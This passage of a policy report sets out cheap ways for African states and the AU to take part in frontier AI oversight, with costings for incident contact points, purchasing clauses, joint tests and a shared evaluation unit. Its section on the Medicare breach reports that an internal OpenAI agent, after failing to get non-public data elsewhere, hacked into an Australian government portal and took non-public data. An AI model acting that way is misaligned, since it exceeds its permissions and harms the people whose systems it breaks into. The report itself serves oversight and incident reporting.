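South Africa and the AU are both members of the G20, which negotiates texts. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The first three are central to overseeing frontier AI.

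South Africa is a member of the G20, but its place there has recently been less secure. In November 2025 President Trump said that the United States would not invite it to the 2026 summit. South Africa should be able to return under a British presidency. The AU, a full member since 2023, could speak for Kenya and other African states without their own seats if they gave it a common position in time.

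That position could be as short as two requests, that developers report serious incidents to every country affected and that independent checks include major African languages. Kenya's test results would support the second request, and countries such as India and Indonesia might back it for the sake of their own languages.

The G20 normally adopts declarations by consensus, which should give South Africa and the AU some bargaining power. But in Johannesburg in 2025, members adopted a declaration even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to it. They could also override an objection from South Africa. They could adopt the compact without the United States, but it would then lack the support of the government with the most power over frontier developers.

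## Which forms of participation are realistic

A national contact point for AI incidents would cost an African government about as much as employing five ordinary officials. A safety institute the size of Britain's would cost about 12 times the budget of Kenya's data protection office. Several arrangements fall between these two in cost, and some African states could start them in 2027.

The rough estimates below assume annual costs of $16,000 for an ordinary official (the average at Kenya's data protection office) and $80,000 for an evaluator, who could earn far more at an AI company.

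| Arrangement | What it needs | Yearly cost | States that could start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point for AI incidents | Five officials, for cover day and night | $80,000 | Any state with a computer incident response team |
| Conditions in public purchasing | Two officials and a template contract | $32,000 | Any state that buys AI services, though large buyers have more leverage |
| Use of American safety disclosures | Two analysts | $32,000 | Any state with a working regulator |
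| Leading a strand of joint tests | The existing Kenyan team, plus $50,000 for model access | $50,000 extra | Kenya |
| Secondments to an institute | Two officials, each with $60,000 in living costs | $152,000 | States with a technical post for them to return to |
| Shared technical unit | Ten evaluators, support staff, computers and model access | $2.5 million | A small group that includes Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa |
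| Full African institute | About 100 technical staff | $80 million | None |
| Independent testing before release | A developer's consent, plus a capable team | Depends on the developer's terms | None |

### A contact point, and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients'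 records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
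| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days, so faster handling in Canberra could have saved nine days at most. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company took too long to reveal the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

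The Australian government also made mistakes. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cyber security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's department found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for an incident like this. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

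An African government could avoid these mistakes cheaply. It could publish one address for AI incidents and have someone watch it at all hours, which takes about five people on 40-hour weeks. A short form could start with the question of whether an AI system had acted without permission, so that the person on duty would know to call a minister as well as a technician. Some African states already have computer incident response teams that could do this, and 39 have cyber security or cybercrime laws, according to Segun and colleagues. A state without such a team could give the job to its telecoms regulator, as Eswatini did with data protection. The AU could keep a list of these addresses so that a developer that has just discovered a breach wouldn't have to search for the right official in 55 countries.

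But a contact point can't make a developer look for incidents or report them. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that Australia plans to require such reports by law. A new regulator would be backed by "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). PM&C's review recommends that the government consider a fixed deadline for reporting, and that the duty to report cover both hacking and misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions.

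African data protection laws would probably not fill this gap, because their breach notices cover personal data and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed any. A state could add a wider reporting duty to its cyber security law, but it would struggle to enforce that duty against a developer with no local office. Australia's review also suggests encouraging developers to base research and safety work in the country, which would increase the government's leverage, but few African states could attract such work soon.

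### Purchasing conditions and American disclosures

A ministry can use a purchasing contract to make an AI developer report to it, without a new law. The contract could require the developer to report serious incidents within 72 hours, share its safety test results in local languages and let officials test the product. If the developer refused, the ministry could withhold payment or buy from someone else. Segun and colleagues note that Rwanda's AI policy already proposes purchasing guidelines for trustworthy AI.

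Such a contract should cover any of the developer's systems that affect the buyer's country. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal system that no customer had bought, so a clause limited to the purchased product would not have covered it. Many ministries will buy AI through a cloud company or a local reseller, which would need to get the same promise from the developer.

A ministry that depends on a model might choose not to enforce its contract, just as Nigeria's data protection commission gave up its orders against Meta. The best time to insist on conditions is therefore before the first purchase. Small states would do better to buy jointly or use a common contract template, but only if they all refuse to sign without the conditions. If one government accepts weaker terms to get a discount, the others lose much of their leverage.

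African buyers could use American state laws as a guide to what to ask for. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit serious dangers, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

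Anyone can read the published frameworks, so two analysts could compare them and brief several African governments at once. The incident reports are harder to get because they go to US state officials, who have no evident duty to share them with African governments. A purchasing contract could require the developer to send the buyer whatever it sends New York, at the same time. Nigeria's competition commission successfully used a similar comparison when it objected that Meta gave Nigerians less protection than Europeans.

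But these laws have gaps. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach and probably would not have covered the Medicare one, since OpenAI says its models accessed the Australian websites during internal training and evaluation. Auditors working under Illinois's law have no obvious reason to check a model's safeguards in Hausa. American legislators could also weaken these laws without consulting any African government, which is a good reason to copy the most useful requirements into contracts.

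### Leading a strand of joint tests

Kenya could take a larger part in the international network's tests almost immediately. Its institute was one of only two outside the leadership to write new tasks for the July 2025 exercise. Adan and colleagues propose five conditions for a fair joint exercise and find that Kenya's participation did not fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Kenya in July 2025 |
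|---|---|
| Leads a type of harm or task, including how to measure and score it | Partly met: it wrote fraud tasks but did not lead a strand or set the scoring |
| Gets model access and computing power directly | Not met |
| Has written access terms that last several years | No public evidence |
| Works on locally relevant tasks, with automated judges that the exercise has checked in each language | Partly met: the judges were least reliable in Swahili and two other languages |
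| May publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: its staff were credited as authors, but had no documented right to reuse the material |

Kenya could ask to lead the fraud strand of the next exercise on these terms. This would require little of Singapore and Britain and give them a team that can tell when an automated judge has misinterpreted a Swahili answer. The $50,000 in the estimate would pay for two rounds of tests on closed models. The Kenyan team should first repeat an earlier exercise on open models to show it can run a full test. The proposal also depends on the network holding another exercise.

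Other African states are not members of the network, but it could still test models in their languages. It tested models in Telugu and Hindi although India has no member institute. Nigerian or South African testers could offer to lead tests in Hausa or Zulu, with Kenya or one of the leading institutes as their sponsor.

### Secondments

Even Australia, which has its own AI Safety Institute, wants more contact with people who work on frontier models. A review by its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends exploring secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements with developers.

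An African regulator would usually be safer sending an official to a government institute for a year than to a company it may have to investigate. The official would learn by running tests and could bring that experience home. No African government is known to have placed an official at one of these institutes, and some of the institutes' work may be too sensitive to share with a visitor.

The biggest risk is that the official doesn't come home. Data protection authorities in Kenya and South Africa already struggle to keep skilled staff, and a year in London would make the official more attractive to other employers. Before the official leaves, the government should fund a job for them to return to and agree with them on a minimum period of service. An institute could also send one of its evaluators to Nairobi or Abuja for a year to train several people at once.

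### A budget for ten evaluators

A small unit could do more than any of these arrangements, because its staff could choose their own tests and repeat them when a developer updates a model. The budget below is for a unit that is based in an African city and rents its computing power.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Ten at $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Other staff | A director, a contracts lawyer and an administrator at $50,000 each | $150,000 |
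| Pensions, insurance and recruitment | 25% of salaries | $237,500 |
| Office and travel | $15,000 for each of the 13 staff | $195,000 |
| Access to closed models | 12 rounds of tests at $25,000 | $300,000 |
| Computing power for open models | One server with eight advanced chips, running all year at $3 per chip per hour | $210,240 |
| Native speakers to mark answers | 10,000 hours at $10 | $100,000 |
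| Isolated test network and security checks | A fixed allowance | $150,000 |
| Reserve | 15% of everything above | $321,411 |
| Total | | $2,464,151 |

The $25,000 for each round of tests is ten times the cost of testing one closed model in AfroBench. The higher figure allows for agents, which work through many steps and use far more text than a model that answers a single question. The eight-chip server has an African precedent in the South African company Lelapa AI, which trained and tested its InkubaLM language model on eight chips that Microsoft provided free. The other assumptions are rougher, particularly the rental price and the security allowance.

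Staffing accounts for 60 percent of the cost before the reserve. If the unit had to pay its evaluators about $190,000 each, roughly the most that Britain's AISI offers below its senior leadership, the total would rise to about $4 million. Doubling the budget for closed models and computing power instead would raise the total to just over $3 million.

An estimate based on AISI's spending is higher. AISI has an annual budget of around $80 million and over 100 technical staff, which is up to $800,000 per person. At that rate, ten evaluators would cost up to $8 million a year. But AISI's budget also covers much larger experiments and a wider research programme, so $8 million is best treated as an upper limit for a modest African unit.

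The $2.5 million unit would cost 37 percent of the Kenyan data protection office's 2024/25 budget, and more than seven times what the office spent on investigations and enforcement, excluding salaries. Kenya should not fund it from the data protection budget, especially as the office is already about $5.7 million a year short of what its five-year plan requires. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda shared the cost equally, each would pay about $821,000, or 12 percent of the Kenyan office's budget.

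The unit would need only 6 percent of the yearly money from the Lawyers Hub's $200 million AI governance fund, but that fund is still a proposal. iAfrica reports that the East African Community has adopted its own regional AI fund, which could be another source of money for the three countries.

The unit would need lasting funding rather than the short-term grants and credits that supported earlier African testing projects. Five years of funding would total $12.3 million.

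For that money, the unit could test safeguards in several African languages, study fraud and long conversations, and check a sample of foreign results. It could not run the most expensive hacking tests well, and should at first leave those to larger institutes.

### A full institute and testing before release

If built on the British scale, the African institute that Segun and colleagues propose would cost twice as much each year as the entire Lawyers Hub fund would provide. If the fund existed, it could pay for a $10 million institute, the size of the American centre, but finding 30 or 40 good evaluators would still be difficult.

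A continental treaty would also take too long. The African Medicines Agency got its first director-general six years after the AU adopted its treaty. If the AU adopted a treaty for an AI institute in 2027, a similar delay would leave the institute without a head until 2033. It would be better to start with the small unit and let it grow if governments use its findings. The unit could also serve as the regional task force that Wiaterek and colleagues propose.

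Independent testing before release is the least realistic arrangement, because African states cannot do it without the developer's consent, however much they spend. The developer would also need to trust the testing unit to keep an unreleased model secure, and the unit would have to finish its tests in the short time before launch. Such access is rare even for governments, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed.

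African testers could have a more limited influence on a release by giving a developer or AISI a ready-made set of Swahili or Hausa tests to run on each new model, in return for the results. This would count as meaningful participation if a failed test led the developer to fix a safeguard before launch. But the testers would have to trust someone else to run the tests properly, and the developer could stop at any time.

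The unit could test models independently as soon as they were on sale. But Adan and colleagues cite research that found testers who probe a model aggressively may lose their accounts or face legal threats. A purchasing contract could protect named testers by allowing them to look for failures and publish any they find.

### Grouping states by what they have done

National income is a poor guide to which states are ready for these tasks. Namibia is considerably richer per person than Kenya but still had no data protection law in early 2026. Egypt has a far larger economy than Eswatini, but Egypt's data protection authority only recently explained basics such as consent, while Eswatini's has fined a public fund. The groups below are based on what public bodies and researchers in each country have already done.

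| Demonstrated capacity | Examples | Realistic next step |
|---|---|---|
| A public body has contributed to international model tests, and a court and regulator have made a foreign technology company change course | Kenya | Lead a strand of joint tests, send staff on secondment and help found a shared unit |
| Authorities have enforced data protection law, and researchers have tested models in the country's languages | Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda | Help found a shared unit, offer a language strand and negotiate purchasing conditions |
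| A data protection authority has issued a fine or restricted a technology, but there is little public evidence of model testing | Angola, Eswatini, Morocco, Senegal | Set up a contact point, put conditions in contracts and send reports of local failures to a shared unit |
| The law or strategy exists, but the institutions are new or have little enforcement record | Egypt, Republic of Congo, Zimbabwe | Set up a contact point, use template contracts and build up the data protection authority |
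| No working data protection authority | Lesotho, Namibia | Name a contact in an existing body and appoint a data protection regulator |

The table leaves out most African states because there is too little public evidence to place them with confidence. Some placements are also debatable. Egypt's AI programme may have strong engineers who have never worked on oversight, and Nigeria's two main regulators performed very differently against Meta. A state should be able to move up by completing a task, such as repeating a published test, and it could be ready for one task long before another.

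### Would the weakest states lose their voice?

If Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa did most of the technical work, they could end up setting priorities for the whole continent. They are large economies with widely spoken languages, and their priorities may differ from those of Lesotho or the Central African Republic. Their testers would have reason to start with Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, although safeguards may be weakest in languages with far fewer speakers.

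This objection is serious, but treating every state the same would not address it. iAfrica reports that 52 African countries signed a declaration on AI in 2025, so almost all of them already have the kind of voice that comes from signing one. Most still lack someone to investigate a local failure and get the developer to respond.

A shared unit could provide that service to states that don't pay for it. It could accept incident reports from any AU member and reserve part of its testing time, perhaps a fifth, for problems raised by AU states outside the unit. All 55 states should still agree on the AU's common positions, with the technical group supplying evidence. The African Group's division of labour in climate talks is a useful model. Small states would still have less influence over daily work than the founders, and the reserved time would only partly make up for this.

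### Would foreign tests deepen dependence?

If African states relied on British tests and American disclosures, others would decide which dangers matter. Foreign institutes have given little attention to some African concerns, such as how models respond to people in distress who use Swahili. A government that grew used to free foreign reports might also never hire anyone to check them.

Refusing the reports would not make the government independent, though, because it would still be exposed to the same models and would know less about them. African medicines regulators already share assessments while making their own decisions, and they would gain little by repeating every test. AI regulators could likewise use foreign results for dangers that differ little between countries, such as a model's ability to break into a widely used operating system. They should spend their own testing budgets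 on local languages, local fraud and public services, where foreign evidence is weakest.

The shared unit could also repeat a few foreign tests each year and publish any differences in the results. This would require only a small part of its budget and would help African governments decide which foreign results to trust. They should also draw on several institutes, so that a change of government in London or a new law in Washington would not leave them without evidence.
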